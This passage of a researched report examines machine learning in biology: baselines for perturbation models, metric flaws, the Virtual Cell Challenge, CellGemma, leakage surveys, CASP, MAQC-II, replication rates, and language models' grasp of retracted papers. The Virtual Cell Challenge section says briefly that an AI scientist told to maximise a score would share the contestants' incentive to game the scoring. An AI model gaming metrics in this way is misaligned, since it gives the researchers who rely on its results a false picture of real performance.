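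The baseline to beat was the additive one. For each gene in the cell, it predicts the activity after boosting genes A and B together as

activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − activity in unaltered cells

All three values are logarithms. Suppose a gene's activity on a base-2 scale is 4 in unaltered cells, 5 with A boosted and 6 with B boosted. The additive baseline predicts 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 with both boosted. Each unit is a doubling, so boosting A alone doubles the gene's activity, boosting B alone quadruples it, and the baseline predicts that boosting both increases it eightfold. A second baseline, called "no change", always predicts the value in unaltered cells, which is 4 here.

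All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The main measure was the error on the 1,000 most active genes, but the overall result was the same on other measures, including the error on the genes that changed most. The additive baseline uses only the data on single-gene changes, which were in every model's training set, so a model could have matched it by learning to add their effects.

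Adding the effects of two single-gene changes can't predict an interaction, where the joint effect differs from the sum by more than chance would explain. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. None of the seven models detected them better than the no-change baseline, even though this is where a complex model should improve on addition. The baseline can detect interactions because it predicts that changing a pair of genes has no effect, which differs from the sum wherever the single effects are large. The models mostly predicted joint effects smaller than the sum. They rarely predicted larger ones, and those predictions were even more rarely correct.

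### Genes that no one has changed before

If a gene is absent from the training data, its individual effect is not available to add. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore used two other baselines, on three datasets. The mean baseline averages all the responses in the training set and predicts that average for every new gene. The linear model describes each gene with ten numbers derived from the training data and combines them using fitted weights. No deep-learning model consistently beat either baseline.

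Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested whether the large models had learned anything useful in pretraining. They extracted the numerical descriptions of genes from scGPT and scFoundation and put them into the linear model. This version beat the mean baseline but did not consistently beat the linear model that had learned only from the training data. Adding information from Perturb-seq experiments on a different type of cell did help consistently. Measurements of the effects of gene changes were evidently more useful than a far larger number of measurements of unaltered cells.

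In a Pfizer study, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

The models' developers had reached more favorable conclusions partly because they chose weaker baselines. Roohani and colleagues compared GEARS with a no-change baseline, a method that passes effects along a network of genes, and CPA, which was not designed for unseen genes. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in the scGPT paper seems to have reverted to predicting no change for every unseen gene.

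The problem here is weak baselines, not data leakage. The published scores may all be correct, and anyone who reran the code would get them again. Splitting the data more strictly would not have revealed the problem, because the models still would not have been compared with stronger baselines. An AI scientist that reused the developers' code and comparisons would inherit the weak baselines.

### How the average can win

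The mean baseline makes the same prediction whichever gene is changed, so it can't help a biologist decide which gene to study. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) traced its surprisingly good scores to the two most common measures. One is mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured activity. The other is Pearson delta, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in activity relative to unaltered cells.

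A hypothetical experiment measures the activity of 1,000 genes on a logarithmic scale. Every gene change raises the same 100 genes by one unit, perhaps because the procedure stresses the cells. Each change also moves ten other genes by two units, five up and five down, with a different ten for each change.

A method that always predicts the average response can have a lower mean squared error than a model that finds the effects specific to each gene change. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 genes, one gene change affects 100 genes in the same way as other changes do, and ten more in a way specific to it. The average predicts the 100 shared effects correctly but misses the ten specific ones, each of size 2, because individual effects cancel out over many gene changes. Its mean squared error is 10 × 2² ÷ 1,000 = 0.04. A rival model finds all ten, but random noise puts each of its 1,000 predictions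 off by 0.25 in either direction, so its mean squared error is 0.25² ≈ 0.06.

| Measure | Average response | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all genes (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of changes from unaltered cells | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mean squared error, the ten specific genes (lower is better) | 4.00 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of differences from the average response | none | 0.62 |

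On the two common measures, the average narrowly beats a model that captures every effect specific to the gene. Mean squared error averages the ten genes with 990 others, so they have little influence, and predicting the shared shift is enough to raise the correlation. On the other two measures, the model beats the average.

Mejia and colleagues found both effects in 10,000 simulated datasets and two real ones. They proposed measures that compare each response with the average response instead of with unaltered cells, and that give more weight to the genes that distinguish one gene change from the others. They kept every gene in the calculation, which is sensible because a measure that covered only the ten genes in the example would not penalize a model for predicting changes in the other 990 that did not occur.

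The choice of measure affects training as well as testing. Training a model to minimise mean squared error can lead it to predict the average, a failure known as mean collapse or mode collapse. When Mejia and colleagues retrained GEARS to minimise the weighted error instead, its predictions collapsed less and its performance improved.

### The case for the deep models

In October 2025, Miller and colleagues extended this argument in a direct reply to the critics, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They tested whether each of 13 measures could separate good predictions from uninformative ones on 14 datasets, using negative controls such as the mean as the uninformative predictions. For a positive control, the earlier paper had split the cells with the same gene change into two halves and used one half to predict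 the other, which shows about how well any model could do given the noise in the experiment. Miller and colleagues used a new version of this positive control.

A well-calibrated measure should rate the duplicate far better than the mean baseline. Mean squared error and Pearson delta often failed to do this, while weighted and rank-based measures did it consistently. On the well-calibrated measures, the deep-learning models beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines. In some cases they also beat the additive baseline on pairs of genes.

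This is a strong answer to the results on unseen genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a main error measure closely related to mean squared error, and their second measure was Pearson delta. A model that had learned something specific could therefore have scored worse than a prediction of the mean, for the reasons in the example.

The reply is weaker for changes to pairs of genes. The additive baseline is informative because it uses the effects of changing each gene alone, and the deep models beat it only sometimes. They also did poorly on pairs when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored only the genes that changed most, where dilution should matter less. For most measured genes, the same study found that the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one gene change to another. A better measure wouldn't make those predictions specific to each gene change, although better training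 might.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. Researchers who need a shortlist of genes for the laboratory care about the ranking, while those who want to replace the experiment also need the sizes of the changes. A model with a larger squared error than the average is defective for that second use.

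Later work has adopted parts of both arguments. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) treats beating the mean baseline as the test of whether a model has learned anything specific. *AmbiModBench* (2026) checks its measures by scoring blends that range from the average response to an independent repeat of the experiment. Progress on the models themselves has been slower. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) introduced a model designed to avoid mean collapse. Its weighted error on the genes that changed most was 3% lower than that of the next-best model.

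### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A contest with hidden answers prevents entrants from choosing which methods to compare their models with and how to measure performance. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched one in 2025 with a first prize of $100,000. It reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released part of the data for training and withheld the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

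Arc Institute chose the three measures used to score its contest, but entrants could still exploit them. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model did worse than the baseline on one measure, the average error across all genes. Because the rules did not penalise a score below the baseline, the top teams concentrated on the other two measures.

Another measure tested whether each prediction was closer to the correct response than to the responses to other gene changes. Teams found they could raise this score by exaggerating their predictions. Once a predicted change is much bigger than any real one, its distance from a measured response depends mainly on whether the predicted and measured directions of change match for each gene, so the exaggeration does not lower the score. The third-place team scaled its predictions for this purpose. Lapierre reports in *The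 Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that some leading entrants named their models "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion". An AI scientist told to maximise the score would have the same incentive.

The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained deep-learning model with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team reported that purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines on two of the three measures. Lapierre's simple regression on averaged data came 38th overall and first on Pearson correlation, one of the additional measures. But a deep-learning model from Altos Labs won a separate prize for the most consistent results across seven measures, so the deep models' success was not entirely due to exploiting the scoring.

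Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task, scored on six measures. Teams had to predict the effects of gene changes in types of cell for which Arc supplied only measurements of unaltered cells. They could train on any data. The results came out in November, and DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) compared the leading entries. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.440. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 0.335, and the drug company Xaira scored 0.326.

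The top five teams all started from measured responses to the same gene changes in other types of cell and adjusted them to fit the new cells. Other laboratories had already published data on nearly all of the 300 test genes. The rules allowed teams to use these data, and the question was whether a model could handle new cells, not new genes, so this was not leakage. The teams' approach also fits Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' finding that data on gene changes in another type of cell helped more than anything else. Illumina (2026) credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of such data. FlowState cleaned up 222 public datasets and used no pretrained foundation model. Xaira used a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but combined its output with measured responses and corrected the result statistically.

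Arc's analysis of the entries found a new version of mean collapse. The top ten models in the validation round predicted that the same gene change would have very similar effects in different types of cell, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, but the measured similarity was only 0.55. The models had learned what the cell types have in common but missed many of their differences. They also predicted too many effects. A typical gene change significantly altered 22 to 44 other genes, while Illumina's winning model predicted about 500. The baseline to beat for this task is a direct measurement from another type of cell, and David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models did not yet add much to it.

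### CellGemma

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania released CellGemma, a language model that predicts how cells respond to gene changes, drugs and immune signals. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns how each response differs from the average. Repeating the average therefore gives it no advantage. Across 32 test settings, CellGemma captured 49% of the signal that any model could capture from the data, compared with 33% for the mean baseline.

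Wang and colleagues call CellGemma the only method with broad coverage to beat that baseline. However, PyTorchKR's *CellGemma* (2026) notes that only two of the nine models compared, including CellGemma itself, could run all 32 settings. CellGemma still beat the mean in all 32, and this result is more convincing because the correlation measure used tends to make the mean look better than it is.

CellGemma's margin over the mean was generally wider for drugs than for gene changes. On new drugs in one large dataset, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the measured changes, against 0.26 for the mean. On unseen genes in four types of cell, it scored 0.45 to 0.60 against 0.34 to 0.56, and on data from the Virtual Cell Challenge it scored 0.16 against 0.11. For pairs of genes that the model had seen singly, it scored 0.74 against 0.53. But the comparison does not include the additive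 baseline, which is the natural baseline for pairs and had beaten all seven models in 2025.

The team also tested the model's suggestions in the laboratory. They used CellGemma to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can recognise and attack. Some of the chosen compounds, none of which had appeared in the training or evaluation data, increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though they added almost nothing in one of the three cell lines. Wang and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept. It shows that the model can pick compounds that work, but not whether it picks them better than a simple rule would, such as choosing compounds that resemble ones already known to raise GPNMB. Finding out would require testing both sets of picks on the same cells.

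## How common are these failures, and which breakthroughs held up?

The ovarian blood test, the Duke signatures and the tumour microbes became well known because they failed, so they can't show how often research of this kind fails. Measuring that would require redoing every analysis in a random sample of papers. The nearest substitute is a set of reviews in which specialists read papers from their own field and looked for mistakes.

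### Counting papers with leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage, in 17 fields, in their 2023 survey. The list they maintain at Princeton University had grown by May 2024 to 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. Twenty of the reviews also give the number of papers examined, and in those 20 combined, 560 of 1,014 papers had leakage or a related error, or 55%. The share runs from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in two small reviews. Three of the 20 deal with molecular biology or genomics:

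| Field and year of review | Papers examined | Papers affected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology, 2012 | 59 | 42 (71%) | Dependence between training and test samples |
| Molecular biology, 2022 | 18 | 13 (72%) | Dependence between training and test samples |
| Genomics, 2022 | 41 | 23 (56%) | Feature selection on all the data |

That makes 78 of 118 papers, or about two-thirds, but this is not the failure rate of machine learning in biology, because reviewers tend to look where they already suspect trouble. For example, the 2012 row appears to be Park and Marcotte's work on protein pairs, where almost any random split leaks information between the training and test sets. The grand total also depends on which fields someone happened to check, since one review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 papers.

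A paper on the list may also have reached the right conclusion. The colon classifier, for example, still worked fairly well after Ambroise and McLachlan removed the leakage.

Other problems make the total too low. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistake, which makes reviews hard to find, and because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, on their blog AI Snake Oil, they say they suspect that about 650 papers is a vast underestimate. They add that journals almost never retract faulty papers, so counting retractions would not help. The list therefore probably understates the number of affected papers and overstates the share of all papers affected.

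### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews show no sign that the problem has gone away. Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, examined 70 studies that combined at least two kinds of omics data. They rated 48 of the 59 prediction studies at high risk of bias and the other 11 as raising some concerns. Only 11 of the 59 stated that they had kept feature selection or other learned steps inside the training folds, and only one tested its complete model on a separate group of patients. A high-risk rating does not prove that a study made an error, and some teams may have taken precautions they did not report.

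The studies were also far from independent, because 62 of the 70 used data from the breast cancer patients in TCGA. Most of the field has therefore been testing new models on the same patients since 2019.

Most of the studies had another problem with their labels. Researchers sort breast tumours into subtypes with PAM50, a test that measures the activity of 50 genes. All 57 studies that predicted these subtypes used gene activity as an input, and none reported leaving out the PAM50 genes. The models could therefore partly reconstruct the test that had produced the labels, much as the kidney disease models reconstructed the diagnostic rule. Pilodiya and colleagues do not count this as leakage in itself, since imitating the test may be useful, but it makes high accuracy unsurprising.

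Two reviews of brain research indicate how much leakage can add to a score. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 119 evaluations of models that diagnose schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain. Leakage affected 74 of them, 25 had none, and the other 20 were not described fully enough to tell. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without, though some of that gap may come from differences between the datasets. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes a cleaner comparison, in which one team scored the same dataset of brain images in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when images of the same person could appear in both the training and test data, and 66% when they could not. Only two of the 44 studies in that review met all three of its criteria for a credible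 result.

### Does the code still run?

Reviewers could find more errors if they could rerun the analyses, but they usually can't. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested this on a large scale. A Jupyter notebook is a file that holds code together with its results and the author's notes. They collected 27,271 notebooks linked to 3,467 biomedical papers and wrote a program to rerun those that used the Python language and listed the software they needed:

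- 15,817 notebooks qualified for the attempt.
- For 10,388 of these, the listed software could still be installed.
- 1,203 ran to the end without an error.
- 879 gave the same results as the original, or 5.6% of those attempted.

Old software explains part of this, so Samuel, Mietchen and two colleagues tried again in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026). They built a separate software environment for each of 116 projects and used a program to work out which packages were missing. Of the 443 notebooks, 59 ran without errors and 15 matched the original output completely. Some of the mismatches are not failures, because about a quarter of the notebooks contained random numbers, the current time or something similar, which can change the output on every run.

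Reproduction often fails even when a person reruns the code and can fix problems that would stop an automated rerun, such as a wrong file path. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, reran 19 notebooks by hand from papers in all sciences that *Nature* published in 2024, and reproduced only two. They spent up to an hour on errors unrelated to software installation. Eleven notebooks failed because data files were missing. Workshops at the US National Institutes of Health in 2018 and 2019 tried to reproduce five bioinformatics studies and succeeded with none, according to *The five pillars of computational reproducibility*. Asking for the data seldom works either. AI Snake Oil cites a study of about 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not.

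These counts cover all kinds of analysis, not only machine learning, and a notebook that no longer runs may once have given a correct answer. But they do show that outsiders can check only a small part of the literature by rerunning it, which is another reason to treat 648 as a minimum.

### The protein structure contest

The best-known success is predicting protein structures. For decades researchers tried to calculate a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

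CASP tests prediction methods on proteins whose structures are not yet public, so entrants cannot tune their methods to the answers. Laboratories that have just worked out a structure by experiment, or are about to, give the organisers only the protein's sequence. Entrants submit their predictions by a deadline. Assessors who are not competing then compare the predictions with the measured structure, without knowing which team made which.

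The main score, GDT, measures how much of the protein the prediction puts in the right place. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The score is the average of the four:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

A prediction with 80% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 92% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 92.5. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) called AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date.

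A hidden structure can still resemble a known one, so secrecy alone does not rule out similarity leakage. CASP therefore gives separate scores for the hardest proteins, which have no known structure that can serve as a template. AlphaFold 2's median score on these was 87.

Later experiments have largely confirmed the result. Crystallographers led by Thomas Terwilliger compared AlphaFold predictions directly with the experimental maps they use to build structures. Many predictions matched very closely, but others did not, including some that AlphaFold had marked as highly reliable. In those, whole sections of the protein were distorted or at the wrong angle to each other. The group recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses that still need an experiment when the details matter.

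AlphaFold 2 also normally predicts a single shape for each protein, although many proteins switch between several, and it leaves out the drugs and other small molecules that bind to them. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, includes small molecules, but it usually misplaced them when Morehead and colleagues tested it on uncommon binding pockets.

The contest now includes harder problems. According to 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, the seventeenth round, held in Rome in late 2026, covered complexes of several proteins, immune complexes, and judging how accurate a predicted model is. A joint team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several categories with a system that runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a much larger atlas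 of predicted structures that other researchers made with a model called ESMFold2. The atlas's size is not evidence of its accuracy, though, since very few of the proteins in it will have a measured structure for comparison.

### Thirty thousand models of gene activity

A blind test can also reveal that a prediction doesn't work. The largest early blind test in omics was MAQC-II, a project led by the US Food and Drug Administration. The MAQC Consortium gave 36 teams the same six microarray datasets and asked them to predict up to 13 outcomes in rodents or cancer patients (*The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices*, 2010). The teams chose their own methods and built more than 30,000 models. They had to freeze each model before the consortium tested it on samples the teams hadn't seen.

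The organisers had included four disguised controls among the outcomes. Two were the patient's sex, which is easy to predict from gene activity, and two were random labels, which no model can predict better than chance.

The consortium scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. When the two groups are the same size and the model is equally accurate on both, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy and 0.2 to 60%.

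| Outcome | Average coefficient on hidden samples |
|---|---|
| Patient's sex (two datasets) | Above 0.7 |
| Oestrogen receptor status of breast tumours | Above 0.7 |
| Liver damage in rats | Above 0.7 |
| Response of breast cancer to chemotherapy | About 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Survival in myeloma and neuroblastoma (four outcomes) | About 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Whether a chemical causes cancer in rodents (two outcomes) | About 0.1 to 0.4 |
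| Random labels (two datasets) | About 0 |

The choice of outcome explained more than 65% of the variation in scores. No other factor, including the algorithm and the method of choosing genes, explained as much as 8%. Simple methods often did as well as complicated ones.

Sample size does not explain why some outcomes were easy to predict. The MAQC Consortium's teams used the same 130 breast tumours, measured on the same chips, to train models for both oestrogen receptor status and response to chemotherapy. They predicted receptor status well and response to chemotherapy poorly. For myeloma, they had 340 patients and still could not predict survival well.

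The easy outcomes were all facts about the patient or animal at the time of sampling. The chip measures the gene for the oestrogen receptor, so a model predicting receptor status has little to infer. The hard outcomes came later and depended on treatment, chance and many other factors that a microarray does not measure. For some outcomes that matter to doctors, predictions based on gene activity were not clearly better than those based on ordinary clinical information. The Duke team had claimed success at one of the hard tasks, predicting response to chemotherapy.

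MAQC-II is also reassuring about cross-validation. Across 18,060 models, the scores that teams estimated from their training data correlated at 0.84 with the scores on hidden samples. For the 13 models that the consortium picked in advance as the best for each outcome, the correlation was 0.95, although the estimates were slightly too high for most outcomes. A few teams drastically overestimated their models' performance, partly because they had chosen the genes outside the cross-validation.

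The models also helped reveal errors in the data. Nearly all of them predicted a different sex from the one recorded for eight neuroblastoma patients, and when the consortium checked the records, three of the eight were wrong.

### What the successes had in common

Some results might have held up because the modellers could not see the test data, the right answers came from physical measurements, data were ample, and the assessors had no stake in the result.

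| Work | Hidden test data | Measured answer | Ample data | Independent assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 at CASP | Yes | Yes, positions of atoms | Yes, about 170,000 known structures | Yes |
| MAQC-II | Yes | For some outcomes | No, 70 to 340 training samples | Yes |
| Ovarian blood test | Diagnoses masked, but all samples from one laboratory | Yes, diagnosis | No, 100 training samples | No |
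| Duke signatures | The team reported some blinded tests | Yes, but some labels reversed | No, 60 cell lines | No |
| Tumour microbes | No | Yes, type of cancer | Yes, 17,625 samples | No |

The tumour microbe study had plenty of data and reliable labels, but its conclusions did not hold up. MAQC-II had little data, yet its scores were credible, including the low ones. Hidden test data and independent assessors seem to determine whether a score can be trusted, while ample data and a measurable answer help determine whether it can be high. These five cases were picked for their fame, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

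Hiding the answers is also not enough if the test samples share a flaw with the training samples, as they probably did in the ovarian study. CASP's structures come from many laboratories, each working on its own protein, so no single batch effect can reveal the answers. The assessors also need a measure that entrants can't exploit, which the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge lacked.

Outside assessors also matter for automated systems. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general-purpose coding agents could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and known structures, and much worse without it. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

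### Are people to blame, or machine learning?

In 2019, after a talk by the statistician Genevera Allen, several news outlets reported that machine learning was causing a crisis in science. Argamon (2019), in *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning*, replied that the cause was poor reasoning and poorly controlled experiments, which long predate machine learning. In the 1930s, for example, researchers in Iowa reported that preschool raised children's IQ. Critics soon showed that statistical artefacts could explain the results, but no one concluded that statistics was causing a crisis in science.

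MAQC-II gives this view some support. Among the 17 teams that analysed every outcome, the average coefficient, excluding the random labels, ranged from 0.26 to 0.53 on identical data. The best teams came mainly from companies with years of experience, and the worst consisted mainly of graduate students and less experienced researchers. Older methods are also vulnerable, since leakage in the civil war papers affected logistic regression as well as the complex models. The correct procedure for choosing genes had been published by 2003, before most of the affected papers.

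But the same mistake can do more damage with a more flexible model. In Lavertu and colleagues' peptide study, leakage inflated the neural network's score more than the linear model's. AI Snake Oil adds that machine-learning code is longer and less standardised than older statistical code, and that peer reviewers are not expected to read it. Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless mostly blame hype. Researchers who expect a model to work will keep adjusting it after a poor score and stop after a good one, which amounts to post-hoc selection, even if unintentional.

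Argamon is right that people made nearly all of these errors and could have avoided most of them. But the choice of tool still matters, because machine learning offers more ways to make such errors and often hides them behind a better score. Researchers who know about the danger can still make these mistakes. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* retested a published model based on gene activity in mothers' blood and concluded that leakage had probably inflated its performance. The first attempt at the retest had made the same mistake, which went unnoticed until a reviewer pointed it out.

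## Would a system trained on published biology absorb its errors?

An AI scientist would learn from papers about both machine learning and laboratory experiments, and many of those experiments don't replicate either. A system that treated every published finding as true would build on many false ones. Current language models repeat discredited findings, but they have some ability to tell strong claims from weak ones.

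### How often laboratory findings replicate

The most detailed evidence comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. Peer reviewers had to approve each protocol and analysis plan before laboratory work began. The project completed only 50 of the experiments, from 23 papers. One obstacle was that the data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for just four of the 193 experiments (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

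Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, compared 158 effects from these experiments with the originals. Of the 97 positive effects they could check for statistical significance, 42 (43%) were significant in the same direction as the original. If the original results had been accurate, about 87% should have been. On a broader test that combined five criteria, 40% of the positive effects replicated, compared with 80% (12 of 15) of the null effects, where the original paper had reported no effect. The median positive effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments.

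These failures don't prove the original findings false. Most of the effects (79%) pointed in the same direction as in the original studies, although chance alone would give 50%. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen had earlier reported even lower success rates, 25% and 11%, but released very little information about the studies that failed.

High-impact papers may not be typical, so a network of Brazilian laboratories tested more ordinary work and published its results in 2025. It chose experiments from Brazilian papers that used one of three common methods: a dye test that shows how many cells are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Up to three laboratories repeated each experiment, and a committee that had not seen the results decided which replications were valid. Of the 45 experiments with a valid replication, nine (20%) gave a statistically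 significant effect in the same direction as the original. The median difference between treated and untreated groups fell from 80% in the original papers to 8% in the replications.

The replication rate depends heavily on the criterion. In 19 of the 45 experiments (42%), at least half of the laboratories involved judged the replication successful, though many of these laboratories used loose standards. The measurements also varied more than the organisers planned for, so some replications were too small to detect the original effect. Among the 35 experiments with enough data, the share with a significant effect in the same direction rose only to 26%.

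### How many positive findings are true

A standard calculation explains how honest, competent laboratories could produce a literature like this. Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their experiments have a power of 50%, meaning that they detect half of the real effects, and a false-positive rate of 5%. They will detect 50 of the 100 true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 45 of the 900 false ones. The share of positive findings that are true is

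50 ÷ (50 + 45) ≈ 53%

Suppose an AI scientist proposes a drug because one paper reports that gene A activates gene B, a second that gene B drives tumour growth, and a third that the drug blocks gene A. The proposal depends on all three findings being right. If each has a 53% chance of being right and they are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.53³, or about 15%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions:

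| Assumption changed | Positive findings that are true | All three findings true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 15% |
| Half of the hypotheses are true | 91% | 75% |
| 1% of the hypotheses are true | 9% | Less than 0.1% |
| Power is 80% | 64% | 26% |
| Power is 20% | 31% | 3% |
| False-positive rate is 20% | 22% | 1% |

The share of tested hypotheses that are true matters most, and nobody knows what it is. It is presumably high when a laboratory tests a drug with a well-understood mechanism and very low when it screens thousands of genes. The 5% false-positive rate is also optimistic because it assumes a correct analysis, and data leakage and post-hoc selection raise it. A procedure like the one behind the noise signature finds an effect almost every time, whether or not one exists, so only 10% of its positive findings would be true, the same share as before testing.

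The standard assumptions fit the cancer project's results reasonably well. If 53% of the original findings were true and each replication had an 87% chance of confirming a true one, about 47% would replicate, close to the 43% observed. But many other combinations of assumptions would fit equally well.

Negative findings are more often right in this calculation. The laboratories correctly reject 855 false hypotheses and miss 50 true ones, so about 94% of their negative findings are right. This fits the higher replication rate for null effects in the cancer project, although 15 effects are too few to prove much. The 50 missed hypotheses matter too. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, describe laboratory research as a way of selecting treatments for trials in patients, and point out that no one has measured how often it rejects treatments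 that have real effects.

Journals' preference for positive results does not change the 53% figure. As *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) explains, publication bias affects how many findings of each strength are published, but not what share of the published findings at a given strength reflect real effects. The harm comes from the missing negative results. Suppose ten laboratories test every hypothesis and publish only positive findings. A false hypothesis then has a 40% chance of at least one positive paper, and a true one is almost certain to have one. Individual positive findings are still true 53% of the time, but only about 22% of the hypotheses with a positive paper are true. A reader who could see all ten results would have little trouble telling true hypotheses from false ones, because a true hypothesis would have about five positive results and a false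 one usually none or one.

Agreement between papers is strong evidence if the papers are independent. If three laboratories test the same hypothesis, report whatever they find and all get a positive result, then under the same assumptions the hypothesis is 99% likely to be true. But papers often share data, methods or authors. About a dozen studies, for example, reused the tumour microbe tables. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* checked published claims about how drugs affect genes against large-scale experiments, and found that claims from centralized communities were less likely to replicate.

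### Would an AI scientist make the bias worse?

Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI scientists will amplify the bias in the literature in three steps. A search for evidence on a hypothesis tends to retrieve papers that support it. A language model then turns mixed evidence into a confident summary. Finally, an automated reviewer favours fluent, new claims, which become the starting point for the next round of research.

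Chauhan assigns the steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together amplify the bias by a factor of 2.18. Chauhan acknowledges that these numbers are assumptions loosely based on related research, and no one has measured them in a working AI scientist. It is also unclear what the amplified figure means. In psychology, Chauhan estimates that 92% of published hypotheses appear successful and 36% replicate, a gap of 0.56. Multiplying this by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a gap between two proportions can't exceed 1. Chauhan calls the result an index rather than a probability, but without a unit it can't be checked against anything. The paper also says that Amgen reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies, but Errington and colleagues report 11%, which would be about six studies.

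The qualitative argument is more plausible, and its second step has some direct support. Chauhan cites a study of scientific summaries in which language models were nearly five times as likely as people to overstate the original paper's findings. The other steps need to be tested separately, and researchers have started with the easiest case, retracted papers.

### Retracted papers

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three language models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran offline, so they could use only what they had learned in training. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. When a model did recognise a retraction, it usually gave the wrong reason for it.

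The models may have contained more information than they used. They often replied that nothing in the abstract indicated a retraction, as if the question were about the text alone. Yet all three recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance would have produced about one such match at most, so they had evidently learned of some retractions in training. They wrongly reported a retraction in only about one in 900 answers on unretracted papers. But when Thelwall asked instead whether papers contained clear errors of method, the models reported them in most of the articles, and Gemma 3 did so for at least 97% of the articles from every journal, so these answers can't separate sound papers from unsound ones.

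These were modest models by the standards of late 2026, and an AI scientist would normally be able to search. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. Each tool was asked five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. Two questions asked for an overview of the topic and its main articles, one asked for a summary of the paper, and two asked about the retraction. ChatGPT 5 had the best result, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none.

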